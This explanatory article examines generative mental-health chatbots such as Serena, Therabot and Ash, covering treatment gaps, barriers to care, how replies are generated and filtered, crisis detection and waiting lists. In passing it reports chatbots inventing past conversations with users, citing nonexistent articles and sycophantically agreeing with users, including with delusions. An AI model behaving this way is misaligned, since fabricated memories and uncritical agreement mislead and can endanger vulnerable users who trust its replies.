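# Generative chatbots for mental-health counselling: the case from cost, time, stigma and fear

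## The treatment gap and the argument for chatbots

Generative chatbots for mental-health counselling are programs that talk with people about emotional or psychological difficulties. They compose each reply with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Rule-based chatbots instead choose among replies that people wrote in advance. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and the early version of the mental-health app Woebot were both rule-based. Some generative chatbots, such as Ash and Therabot, are built for mental-health support. Others, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose products that many people also use to talk about their troubles.

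Supporters of generative chatbots for counselling argue that the programs can reach people whom cost, lack of time, stigma or fear keeps away from a human therapist. Brocki, Dyer and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Deep Learning Mental Health Dialogue System* for Serena, a generative chatbot they had built. Whether a chatbot gets more people to talk is a separate question from whether talking to it improves their mental health.

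### Counselling and the people who go without it

Counselling and psychotherapy treat psychological distress through conversation. A client typically meets a trained practitioner for about an hour a week, in person or by video, for anything from a few weeks to several years. "Counselling" often means shorter help with a particular trouble, such as a bereavement, and "psychotherapy" longer or more structured treatment of a diagnosed disorder, but the two overlap and practitioners use the words loosely. Two methods come up most often in work on chatbots. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that works on thoughts and habits. A client who avoids parties for fear of seeming dull might write down what she expects to happen, go to a party, and compare her prediction with what happened. The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed person-centred therapy, which is open-ended.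 The client leads, and the counsellor listens and reflects back what the client seems to feel.

More than a billion people, nearly one in seven worldwide, live with a mental disorder, according to the World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025). The treatment gap, the share of people with a disorder who receive no treatment for it, is about two thirds for depression even in high-income countries. Many of those who do get treatment get very little. In 2021 only 9% of people with major depression worldwide received minimally adequate treatment, which means either a month of medication with four visits to a doctor or eight sessions of psychotherapy. The figure was 27% in high-income countries and below 5% in 90 countries. *Most People Worldwide Lack Good Treatment for Mental Illness* (Mundell, 2025) reports a similar result from a team led by the psychiatrist Daniel Vigo,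 which found that about 93% of people with mental-health or substance-use problems lacked adequate care.

Almost every country is short of mental-health workers. The median country has 13.5 of any kind per 100,000 people, and low-income countries have little more than one. In rich countries, talking treatment is also harder to find than medication. Of the high-income countries that answered a WHO survey in 2024, 80% offered medication for mental illness in primary care, but only 30% offered psychological or social treatment there.

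Newer figures for the United States come from a yearly survey by a federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). Its *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) estimates that about 54.6 million American adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 49.1% of them received no treatment. Medication counts as treatment in this survey and was the most common kind, so the share who went without counselling was larger. Among adults with a serious mental illness, 67.7% received treatment (SAMHSA, 2026), which implies that only about 43% of those with milder conditions did.

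*Undertreatment of people with major depressive disorder in 21 countries*, a study from WHO's World Mental Health Surveys, shows that people miss out on care at several stages. Of the people who had had major depression in the past year, 56.7% thought they needed treatment. Of that group, 71.1% saw a provider at least once, and 41.0% of those who received treatment got enough to meet a minimal standard. Out of 100 people with depression, then, roughly 43 see no need for treatment, 16 see a need but see no provider, 24 start treatment but get too little, and 17 get adequate care. Price, waiting and embarrassment could plausibly explain why the 16 see no provider and why some of the 24 get too little treatment. They are a weaker explanation for why the 43 see no need, although shame may make it harder for some of them to admit one.

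### The reasons people give

SAMHSA asks people who went without treatment, but felt they needed it, why they did not get it. Respondents can name more than one reason. In 2025 the common ones were these:

| Reason | Share who gave it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they should handle it on their own | 72.9% | Attitude |
| Thought treatment would cost too much | 61.4% | Practical |
| Did not have enough time | 48.3% | Practical |
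| Were not ready to start | 47.7% | Attitude |
| Did not know how or where to get treatment | 44.9% | Practical |

Worry about other people's opinions is not on this list, but it is a common reason for avoiding alcohol and drug treatment, given by 41.4%.

These percentages describe a minority of the untreated. In the 2024 survey, SAMHSA found that only 21.0% of untreated adults with a mental illness had sought treatment or thought they should get it (33.5% of those aged 18 to 25 and 8.0% of those aged 50 or older). Of that 21.0%, 65.2% cited cost, so cost was a stated reason for about 14% of all untreated adults with a mental illness (0.210 × 0.652). That number is approximate, partly because SAMHSA has since lowered its estimate of how many adults had a mental illness in 2024 from 61.5 million to 56.4 million. It may also understate how much price matters, since some people may never have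 considered therapy because they knew they could not pay for it.

Surveys elsewhere also found attitudes to be a bigger barrier to treatment than practical obstacles. *Barriers to mental health treatment* (2014) draws on face-to-face interviews with 63,678 people in 24 countries. Among those with a disorder, the most common reason for not starting treatment was seeing no need for it. Among those who did see a need, 63.8% wanted to handle the problem on their own. Attitudes were the main barrier in mild and moderate cases, while practical obstacles were the main barrier in severe ones. This complicates the case for chatbots, because their low price and instant availability address practical obstacles, which weigh most on the people who are most ill and probably need more than a chatbot.

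*Barriers to 12-month treatment of common anxiety, mood, and substance use disorders*, a later paper from the same WHO programme, distinguishes several kinds of attitudes, including stigma, the belief that treatment does not work, and the belief that one's condition is not serious. A private conversation with a chatbot might ease stigma without changing a person's doubts about therapy.

Cost is a bigger barrier in poorer places. *Unmet Needs in Mental Health*, a study of adults in Kailali, Nepal, found that 74.2% of respondents named cost as a barrier and 38.4% called it a major one. Fear of seeming weak was a barrier for 51%, but only 5.6% called it major.

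### The argument in four links

Brocki and colleagues began by asking why most people "cannot or do not want to" have counselling. Regular in-person sessions cost too much for many. Others can pay but may lack the time, since therapy involves scheduling, commuting and childcare as well as the session itself. Some stay away because they fear counselling or because of stigma, the negative judgement of mental illness or of seeking help. This judgement can come from other people (public stigma) or from the person themselves (self-stigma).

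A generative counsellor, they argued, lowers all four barriers. It is cheaper than a human, and people can use it wherever they are without rearranging their day. Their reasoning on stigma and fear was weaker. They wrote that Serena removes most of both because there is "scant evidence" that talking to a program makes people shy the way talking to a person can. That lack of evidence does not show that users are less afraid, which would have to be measured.

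Serena had three intended purposes. It would be a fallback for people who lack the money or time for ordinary therapy. It would help others get used to sharing their thoughts, after which they might book sessions with a human therapist. And it would show, across a wide population, who needs therapy and how they engage with a virtual counsellor. Serena was "not designed as a replacement for traditional therapy".

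The argument depends on four claims, and each could fail while the others hold:

1. **The barrier deters people.** Some people who would benefit from counselling stay away because of cost, time, stigma or fear, and would talk to someone if that obstacle were gone.
2. **The chatbot removes the barrier.** It is in fact cheaper, quicker to reach or less frightening for the people whom the obstacle stops.
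3. **What the chatbot delivers helps.** People who talk to it end up with fewer symptoms, or better lives, than they would have had without it.
4. **Users do not give up something better.** The chatbot adds to the care people get, and does not draw them away from a therapist who would have helped them more.

Surveys give considerable support to the claim about deterrence, but they record what people say held them back, which may differ from what would change their behaviour. In the American figures, 72.9% thought they should cope alone and 61.4% cited cost, so at least 34% gave both reasons, and a free service would remove only one of them. Brocki and colleagues cited a survey in which 56% of people in a mental-health crisis dealt with it alone, yet their four barriers do not include a preference for coping alone. A chatbot may suit people with that preference well, because opening an app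 can feel more like self-help than like asking for help. That would make the case for chatbots stronger than its proponents stated it, but this conjecture needs testing.

A chatbot may remove a barrier for some people but not for others. In low-income countries, where treatment is scarcest, only 27% of people were online in 2024 according to WHO, so most people there cannot use even a free chatbot.

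People in Serena's first group have no access to therapy, so the claim that users give up nothing better is nearly true by definition for them. Actual users are more mixed. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 395 users of Ash who had written comments about therapy. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the sample leaves out the two thirds of survey respondents who wrote nothing usable. Cost was mentioned as a barrier to therapy by 24.3% of the users, shame or stigma by 18.8%, and difficulty of access by 17.5%. But 73.7% had already seen a mental-health professional. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot may have been a return to therapy, and a one-time survey cannot show whether Ash made that return more or less likely.

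The 2023 paper contains no outcome data for any of the four claims. Brocki and colleagues described Serena's replies as seemingly empathetic and engaging, and reported that the chatbot sometimes invented facts about the user. Some test users found its constant questions annoying, even rude. The website had a survey on whether users found the replies helpful, but the paper includes no results from it. The researchers concluded that such a system could be "a low-cost and effective complement" to human counsellors, but they did not show that it was effective.

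The same reasoning is still a standard opening in technical work on these systems. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of mental-health dialogue systems and introduced the systems by citing financial constraints, lack of time, distance, stigma and shame. The review deliberately excluded studies that evaluated clinical effectiveness or user experience, so it can show how the technology developed but provides little evidence on whether it helped anyone.

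### How trials measure improvement

Most chatbot trials measure symptoms with questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about depression over the past two weeks, such as how often the person has felt down or slept badly. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a total of 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and 10 is a common cutoff on both for symptoms that deserve clinical attention. On the GAD-7, 10 to 14 counts as moderate anxiety and 15 or more as severe. In 2025, 6.6% of American adults scored 10 or higher on the GAD-7. Both questionnaires are quick and cheap to use, but their scores are not diagnoses and depend on how people choose to describe themselves.

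A fall in scores does not show that the treatment caused it. People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. Researchers therefore assign participants at random to the treatment or to a control group. A waiting-list control group gets nothing until the trial ends, while an active control group gets another treatment, such as a workbook, a general-purpose chatbot or group therapy.

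To compare results across trials, researchers convert the difference between groups into an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Suppose that 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 use a chatbot in a trial, while 100 similar people stay on a waiting list. Eight weeks later the chatbot group averages 10 and the waiting-list group 13, with a standard deviation of 5. The effect size is (13 − 10) / 5 = 0.6, a medium effect. The chatbot group improved by five points, but two of those points would probably have come without the chatbot. If the comparison group had instead worked through a CBT workbook and finished at 11, the effect size would be only (11 − 10) / 5 = 0.2, although the chatbot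 users did just as well. A waiting-list trial can show whether the chatbot is worth trying for a person with no other option, but a person who could have had the workbook or a therapist needs a trial that compares the chatbot with another treatment.

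## How a generative counsellor produces a reply

### Scripted chatbots

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a person-centred therapist. He meant it partly as a joke, and he chose that kind of therapist because it was the easiest to fake. ELIZA picked a keyword from the user's message and fitted it into a ready-made open question, so a remark about a mother might prompt a question about her. If it found no usable keyword, it sent a catch-all phrase. Brocki and colleagues recount that people enjoyed talking to ELIZA, which surprised Weizenbaum.

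The early version of Woebot and a similar app, Wysa, used machine learning instead of the keywords ELIZA used. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, might label a message as worry about work, and a fixed rule would then choose an exercise to offer. Some of the surrounding chat varied, but people had written the therapeutic advice beforehand. CBT suits this design because a developer can write much of it as rules that pair a feeling with an exercise.

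A clinician can read every line of a scripted chatbot before any user sees it, so the chatbot is unlikely to send something dangerous. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 21 generative systems in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, say this predictability is largely why few studies of the older chatbots looked closely at safety.

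The drawback of rule-based chatbots is that their conversations are shallow. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College who leads the development of Therabot, compared them to the menu on a customer-service phone line in Stephanie Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*. The developer has to foresee every turn the conversation could take, and users get frustrated when theirs is missing. In Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson gave the example of a person who drinks at parties to dull social anxiety. The two problems feed each other, but a rule-based program has to deal with them one at a time. Lee and colleagues point out that many products in everyday use still rely on rules or on older, narrower models, because their makers can predict and control how these behave.

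### Serena, step by step

Serena, the 2023 system from Brocki and colleagues, wrote its own replies using a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers started from a model that other developers had pre-trained on 651 million Reddit posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019. In pre-training, the model learned to produce the next comment in a thread, which gave it a broad ability to answer people but also exposed it to many rude comments.

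Brocki and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. They used 14,300 pairs from transcripts of counselling and psychotherapy sessions, each containing something a client said and the counsellor's answer. They kept only pairs of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a hundred English words. Serena therefore learned mostly from short exchanges, without the long history that a therapist has in mind.

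To answer a user, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the message and the part of the reply it has already written. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A procedure with the name beam search keeps the most promising partial replies at each step and extends them, and in Serena it ended with ten complete candidates. Their quality varied wildly even when the model ranked them about equally, so the researchers added four checks:

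- A contradiction filter compares the sentences of a candidate with one another and with the user's message.
- A toxicity filter rejects threats, insults and obscenity.
- A repetition filter turns sentences into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close, and rejects a candidate that is too close to one of Serena's earlier replies.
- A list of banned phrases removes unhelpful lines such as "you just have to get over it".

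The system sends the likeliest candidate that survives all four. Suppose a client writes: "My mother died in March and I still can't go into her room." Earlier in the chat, Serena has already asked how long she has felt so low. The six likeliest candidates might be these (both the message and the replies are invented):

| Rank | Candidate reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long have you been feeling this low? | Rejected as a repetition |
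| 2 | I don't know what to say. | Rejected as a banned phrase |
| 3 | It's good that you can spend time in her room. | Rejected because it contradicts the message |
| 4 | Only an idiot is scared of a room. | Rejected as toxic |
| 5 | You told me last week how close you two were. | Passes every check and goes to the client |
| 6 | What happens when you get as far as the door? | Passes, but is less likely than number 5 |

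The client has never used Serena before, so there was no conversation last week. The contradiction filter misses this because nothing in her message rules out such a conversation, and the system keeps no record of past conversations to check. Brocki and colleagues reported that Serena often claimed to have seen the user before or to know details of the user's background. They added telltale phrases to the banned list in response. If "you told me last week" were on it, Serena would send the better reply about the door, but "I remember how close you two were" would still not be blocked.

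One hypothesis is that models invent facts when the answers in their training data contain information that is missing from the prompts. Therapy transcripts probably contain many such answers. A counsellor in a tenth session may mention the ninth, but the training pair contains only the client's last remark and the counsellor's reply.

Serena's question-only replies were also hard to filter out. The researchers wrote rules to limit the number of questions, but these often failed because all ten candidate replies were questions. The researchers concluded that they would have to rebalance the training data. Newer chatbots tend to have the opposite fault. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists who read replies from chatbots built on large language models complained that the chatbots asked too few questions and gave generic advice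 in a directive tone.

*PsyChat* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese-language system that tries to decide what kind of reply a client needs before writing one. The system first labels what the client is doing in each sentence, and these labels were right about 85% of the time in tests. It then searches a store of human counselling sessions for the most similar conversation and adopts the counsellor's strategy, such as reflecting a feeling or inviting the client to try something new. A language model uses the labels, the strategy and both conversations to write ten replies, and a separate ranking model picks one.

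PsyChat also shows how a university laboratory can afford to adapt a model. It left its base model of about six billion parameters unchanged and trained only a small correction to it, a method called low-rank adaptation. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. For example, a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The method replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, less than 1% as many as in W.

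### Therabot, Ash and other systems built on large language models

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers have increasingly started from a large language model (LLM), which can handle almost any task that involves text. The cheapest of several ways to turn one into a counsellor is a prompt, a set of written instructions that goes to the model along with the conversation. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a prompt that fixed the order and scoring of the PHQ-9 questions. Another is retrieval, in which the program searches a library of approved material and gives the model the passages that fit the user's message. A later, generative version of Woebot answered from the company's own library where it could and used its model where it could not. Developers can also fine-tune the model, as the makers of Serena and PsyChat did.

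Of the 21 systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, 12 used fine-tuning and nine used prompts, and some used both. Jacobson told Hepburn that prompting is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies, because it does not change the model's underlying behaviour. He has a stake in this, since Therabot relies on fine-tuning, but the review gives him some support, because the systems that depended mainly on prompts had the most visible failures. HopeBot, for example, answered testers' simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

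The Dartmouth team began work on Therabot in 2019, and its first two chatbots failed. The first expressed despair and suicidal thoughts as if it were the patient, and the second kept blaming users' problems on their parents, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). For Therabot, a group that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist developed dialogues that simulate CBT sessions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Jacobson estimated that more than 100 people spent 100,000 hours working on the system.

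The team fine-tuned two openly available LLMs, Falcon-7B and Llama 2-70B, on these dialogues, using a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who is first author of the Therabot trial, told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. That does not fit the version in the trial, since Jacobson also said that it started from Falcon and Llama 2. Both models are now old. Jacobson said that the team can move its training data to newer ones and that the chatbot's behaviour stays fairly similar when it does, but a trial of one version cannot establish that for the next.

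When a user writes to Therabot, the model receives the message, the conversation so far and an instruction to use evidence-based techniques. Its reply may express empathy, ask for more detail or offer a particular exercise. For a user with social anxiety, the exercise is likely to be exposure, in which the user works through a list of feared situations, starting with the easiest. Its developers also trained Therabot to keep a professional distance. If a user declares love for it, the reply should ask about the feeling without declaring love in return.

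Ash, unlike Therabot, is available to the public. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Two of the four researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and a third holds shares in the company. The training material included more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts related to mental health, and clinicians then supplied annotations for fine-tuning. The material covers several schools of therapy, including CBT, psychodynamic therapy and motivational interviewing, so Ash can vary its approach with the user.

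Tech Brew (2025) reported that Ash's therapy data amounts to only about 1% of the data its base model learned from. Most of Ash's fluency must therefore come from ordinary text, and the specialised training mainly shapes how it uses that fluency. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust the model towards replies that people rate highly.

An LLM retains nothing from one reply to the next. Chatbots appear to remember because the program sends earlier text to the model again with each new message, either in full or as notes. Therabot tailored its questions to what users had told it in earlier conversations. Ash summarises each conversation afterwards and suggests ways to start the next one. A stored record makes false memories like Serena's easier to prevent, because a program can check what the chatbot says about last week against the record. But if a language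 model wrote the notes, they may contain errors.

### Detecting risk and bringing in people

Some developers add a risk detector, a separate program that screens messages for signs of crisis, rather than rely on the language model alone to handle a user who may be in danger. A few also arrange for people to step in. Only a minority of the 21 systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed were designed this way. Most had minimal or poorly described safeguards, and several had no way to detect a crisis.

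Ash checks messages from both users and the model in two stages. A fast classifier, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags anything that looks harmful or off-topic. A second LLM then examines each flagged message and either lets it through or replaces it. Hull and colleagues put ten difficult scenarios, including delusions and suicidal thoughts, to the model 100 times each. Only 87.7% of the replies met clinical standards, so in situations like these the check has to catch about one reply in eight.

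In a pilot study with 305 users, the detectors flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians who reviewed them judged every flag correct. The researchers also checked 1,200 random sessions and found no missed crises. However, a sample of that size cannot rule out missed crises in up to about 0.25% of sessions (3 divided by 1,200, the usual rule of thumb for a 95% bound). That would be about 19 missed crises across all the sessions, compared with 76 caught. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, so the detectors were tested on an easier group than the general public.

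Therabot's detector sorts messages by severity and by type, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violence, substance use and dangerous eating behaviour. It treats a plan to die soon as more urgent than thoughts of death without intent to act. When it finds a high risk, a red button flashes in the app and connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line. The software also pages a member of staff, who calls or texts the user. Meanwhile, the model continues to generate new replies to the user. Jacobson argues that some people in crisis will refuse a phone call but continue to type, and that ending the chat would take away the only help they accept.

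Other developers switch to scripts at this point. When one assistant in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues detected suicidal talk, it bypassed ChatGPT and sent prewritten messages that pointed to crisis lines. A script cannot produce an unforeseen sentence that makes the crisis worse, but a user may find it cold and leave. Both designs depend on the software detecting the crisis. Hepburn tried a sentence about having "thoughts of not wanting to be here" on several products. ChatGPT and Claude gave a crisis line number and asked a follow-up question. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, did not show its usual warning, apparently because the sentence contained none of the words that trigger it.

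Detectors that read whole sentences can still miss risk that builds up over a conversation. "I gave my dog to my sister" is harmless alone but alarming after a week of messages about hopelessness. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, found that current models perform much worse on multi-turn conversations than on single texts because they struggle to follow signs of risk that emerge as the context changes.

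Staff in the Therabot trial also monitored every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies such as medical advice, according to Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff had some 26,000 messages to read, plus the replies. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for a product in wide use, and suggest using classifiers to sort the conversations and pass the worrying ones to people. Most of the systems they reviewed had no human monitoring during use.

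### How the design affects access and errors

A generative chatbot, like a scripted one, can answer at any hour without an appointment. Use of Therabot rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

Users can bring up a wider range of things with a generative chatbot than with a scripted one, because the model composes a reply to whatever they write, including mixtures of problems that no scriptwriter foresaw. *It happened to be the perfect thing* reports interviews with nineteen people who use generative chatbots for their mental health. Like users of rule-based chatbots, they valued a listener that was always available and did not judge them. The newer benefits they described were feeling deeply understood, getting a wide range of advice, and being free to work through a problem in role-play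 or fiction.

Adding a user costs little because the expense is mostly computing time. Serena ran on a single graphics processor. Every message that a clinician has to read adds to the cost, so the cost per added user is near zero only if the chatbot runs largely unsupervised.

Because a generative chatbot can compose any reply, its errors are also hard to prevent. A language model produces text that is likely given the text before it, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. Serena, for example, invented a shared past, and another chatbot in the review cited articles that did not exist. Fine-tuning and retrieval make such inventions rarer but do not eliminate them, because users can always write something the developers did not anticipate.

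Over-agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, probably comes largely from training on human ratings. People tend to rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Heinz told Valley News that the models underneath these products can be overly agreeable from the start. This is a serious fault in counselling, because a therapist often has to question what a client believes, and agreement can do harm when the belief is a delusion. Slides on the website of the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, give a mild example. A tired user asks a general-purpose chatbot at 3 a.m. what else there is to talk about, and it lists more topics without suggesting sleep. Slingshot AI states that its clinicians tune Ash to challenge users and end conversations when appropriate.

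Long conversations make these faults more likely. Each reply becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so an early mistake or concession tends to carry forward. The developer's instructions also make up a smaller share of that text as the conversation grows. Serena lost coherence in long exchanges. Newer models can take in far more text, but a person who talks to a chatbot every night for months produces much more text than a typical safety test does.

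## Time: waiting lists, schedules and help at any hour

Lack of time was among the most common reasons Americans gave SAMHSA for not getting treatment they thought they needed. Some people struggle to fit a weekly appointment around work and children. Others could make the time, but no therapist near them has an opening for weeks or months. Generative chatbots have no waiting lists or office hours, so time is the barrier they seem best able to reduce.

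### Shortages and waiting lists

The US government designates places with too few mental-health professionals as shortage areas. An area generally qualifies if it has at least 30,000 people for every psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. At the end of 2025 there were 6,807 of these areas, according to federal data in *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. About 137 million people lived in them, up from 122 million in the 2024 figures. Practitioners there met 27.3% of the need, and ending the shortage would take 6,800 more of them. The share of need met ranged from 5.7% in West Virginia to 52.3% in New Jersey.

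These totals are only a rough guide to how long people wait for counselling, because the test counts psychiatrists, who mostly prescribe medication. The totals may also fall, because HRSA, the federal agency in charge, has provisionally marked some areas for removal from the list.

NHS Talking Therapies, a free national service in England for people with anxiety or depression, received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). Of the referrals that finished a course of treatment, 89.1% had started within six weeks, down from 91.6% the year before. The share fell to 85.2% in June 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026). That is still well above the 75% target. The average wait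 for a first appointment was 21.5 days in 2024–25, according to *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026).

Many patients wait longer than these figures suggest, because the six-week measure leaves out everyone who gave up before finishing a course. Suppose 100 people ask for help, and 80 start within six weeks and finish, 10 start later and finish, and 10 give up while waiting. The official figure would be 80 out of 90, or 89%, although only 80% of those who asked started on time.

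The official waiting time also ends at the first appointment, which for most patients is partly an assessment. In 2021–22 patients waited 21 days on average for their first treatment and another 50 days for their second, according to PoliticsHome. The charity Future Care Capital found in *1 in 4 people waiting for mental health treatment left in limbo* (2023) that about a quarter of patients in late 2022 waited more than 90 days between the two. There is now no reliable national figure for this second wait, because NHS England has found a fault in its data and advises against using the measure.

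Some local services publish their own waits. City & Hackney Talking Therapies (2025), in east London, listed its longest waits in October 2025:

| Stage | Longest wait | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | 5 weeks | 133 |
| Assessment with an interpreter | 14 weeks | 42 |
| Low-intensity treatment | 5 weeks | 39 |
| Low-intensity treatment with an interpreter | 10 weeks | 11 |
| High-intensity therapy, straight from assessment | 21 weeks | 445 |
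| High-intensity therapy, after low-intensity treatment | 25 weeks | 212 |
| High-intensity therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder | 24 weeks | 85 |

A chatbot could most easily imitate low-intensity treatment, which usually means guided self-help or a short course of practical exercises. But patients wait about five weeks for this, while those who need high-intensity treatment from a fully trained therapist wait five months or more. A chatbot could therefore save the most time for the patients it is least suited to treat. It might still give them something to talk to while they wait, or free staff for them by taking on milder cases, but it would not add any high-intensity therapists.

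Waits in other services can be much longer. Among children and young people in England still waiting for a first contact with community mental-health services, the median wait was 321 days in the three months to January 2026, up from 263 a year earlier, according to NHS Providers. In Canada, *About 2 in 5 Canadians living with mental health conditions* (2025), from the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), reports that only half of the people referred to community counselling in 2024–25 received care within 30 days. The year before, one in ten had waited 143 days or more, excluding people who paid privately. CIHI adds that symptoms can worsen during a long wait and that people become less likely to attend their first appointment.

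### Appointments and what a chatbot changes

Once treatment starts, it takes more time each week than the session itself. Patients of NHS Talking Therapies had 8.6 sessions on average in 2025–26. If each session lasts an hour and the journey takes half an hour each way, a course of treatment takes about 17 hours, much of it during the working day. A parent may need childcare for each session, and a shift worker may not know next week's hours when booking the next one.

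Part of this problem can be solved without a chatbot. Video sessions save patients the journey, but patients still need an appointment. The NHS also offers internet-enabled therapy, in which patients work through online material with a therapist's support. It recorded 488,831 of these sessions in 2025–26, 3.9% fewer than the year before. The fall may reflect what services chose to offer, but there is no sign in these figures of a surge in demand for the more convenient format.

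A chatbot needs no appointment. Each new client leaves a therapist with an hour less for everyone else, but a chatbot can talk with thousands of people at once, so a new user does not lengthen anyone's wait. The user can also write while the trouble is happening. A client who panics on Saturday night may describe it to a therapist on Tuesday from memory, after the fear has passed. With a chatbot, a client who avoids parties for fear of seeming dull could write down how she expects one to go on the way there and, on the way home, compare that with what happened. Much of CBT consists of this sort of practice between sessions, and several five-minute contacts may suit it better than one long conversation.

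A fixed appointment also has an advantage, because someone is expecting the client. A person who would otherwise put off an unpleasant exercise may do it because the therapist will ask about it. Most chatbots can send a reminder, but users can ignore it without embarrassment.

### When people use chatbots, and for how long

Few researchers have published logs of when people use generative chatbots for their mental health. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) followed students at a Swiss university who had access for two to four weeks to Safespace, a purpose-built app that ran mainly on GPT-4. The researchers could see when and how much the students wrote, but not what they wrote. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company Safespace Research AG.

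The 20 students in the analysis used the app little, averaging 2.85 sessions each over the whole period and about nine minutes a week. In a typical session, a student typed 40 to 60 words. This is closer to a short diary entry that gets a reply than to a weekly hour of therapy.

The 20 students in Pinna and colleagues' study used the chatbot most on Fridays and Saturdays, and mostly between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. They averaged 17.5 exchanges in those eleven hours and 4.6 in the rest of the day. The researchers take this as a sign that the app fills a gap when counsellors and friends are unavailable, but the evidence is weak. There were only 286 exchanges in total, while 20 students averaging 22 each would have produced over 440, so each average must cover only the students who were active at those hours. A few heavy users could have produced the whole pattern. Because the window runs until 9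 a.m., it may also include use over breakfast or on the way to class.

Dartmouth also reported that people turned to Therabot in the middle of the night. However, Pinna and colleagues note that earlier studies of mental-health chatbots in the general population found more use during working hours. The difference may be that students are awake later. Some people write at hours when no clinic is open, but it is not clear that most do.

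Use also varies widely between products. Users in the pilot study of Ash averaged about 25 sessions each. They had volunteered to try a chatbot, while the Swiss students heard about Safespace from a university counselling service they were already attending.

### KFF's poll on AI and health advice

A much larger group uses general-purpose chatbots. KFF (2026) polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and asked whether they had used AI tools for health information or advice in the past year. For physical health, 29% had. For mental health, 16% had, and the share differed a good deal between groups:

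| Group | Used AI for mental-health information or advice |
|---|---|
| All adults | 16% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 28% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 18% |
| Aged 50 and over | 8% |
| Uninsured | 30% |
| Insured | 14% |
| Black adults | 21% |
| Hispanic adults | 19% |
| White adults | 12% |

The gap between uninsured and insured people is consistent with chatbots reaching those who cannot get other care. But uninsured Americans are younger on average, and younger people use AI more for most purposes, so age probably explains part of the gap.

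Not all of this use resembles counselling. About 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental-health condition, 11% had asked for advice or coping skills, and 10% had compared treatments. Another 9% had talked through their own concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% had asked for help deciding whether to seek professional care. Of those who used AI for mental health, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the replies, though only 27% were very satisfied.

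KFF then asked the 458 people who had used AI for any kind of health question why they had done so. Wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason for 65%. The other major reasons were looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable looking things up in private (36%), receiving test results before they could discuss them with a provider (28%), being unable to afford a provider (19%), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%). The margin of error for this group is plus or minus 6 percentage points.

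These answers cover physical and mental health together. Of the 458 people, 407 had asked about physical health and 234 about mental health. The poll therefore cannot show how many people turned to a chatbot because they were waiting for a therapist.

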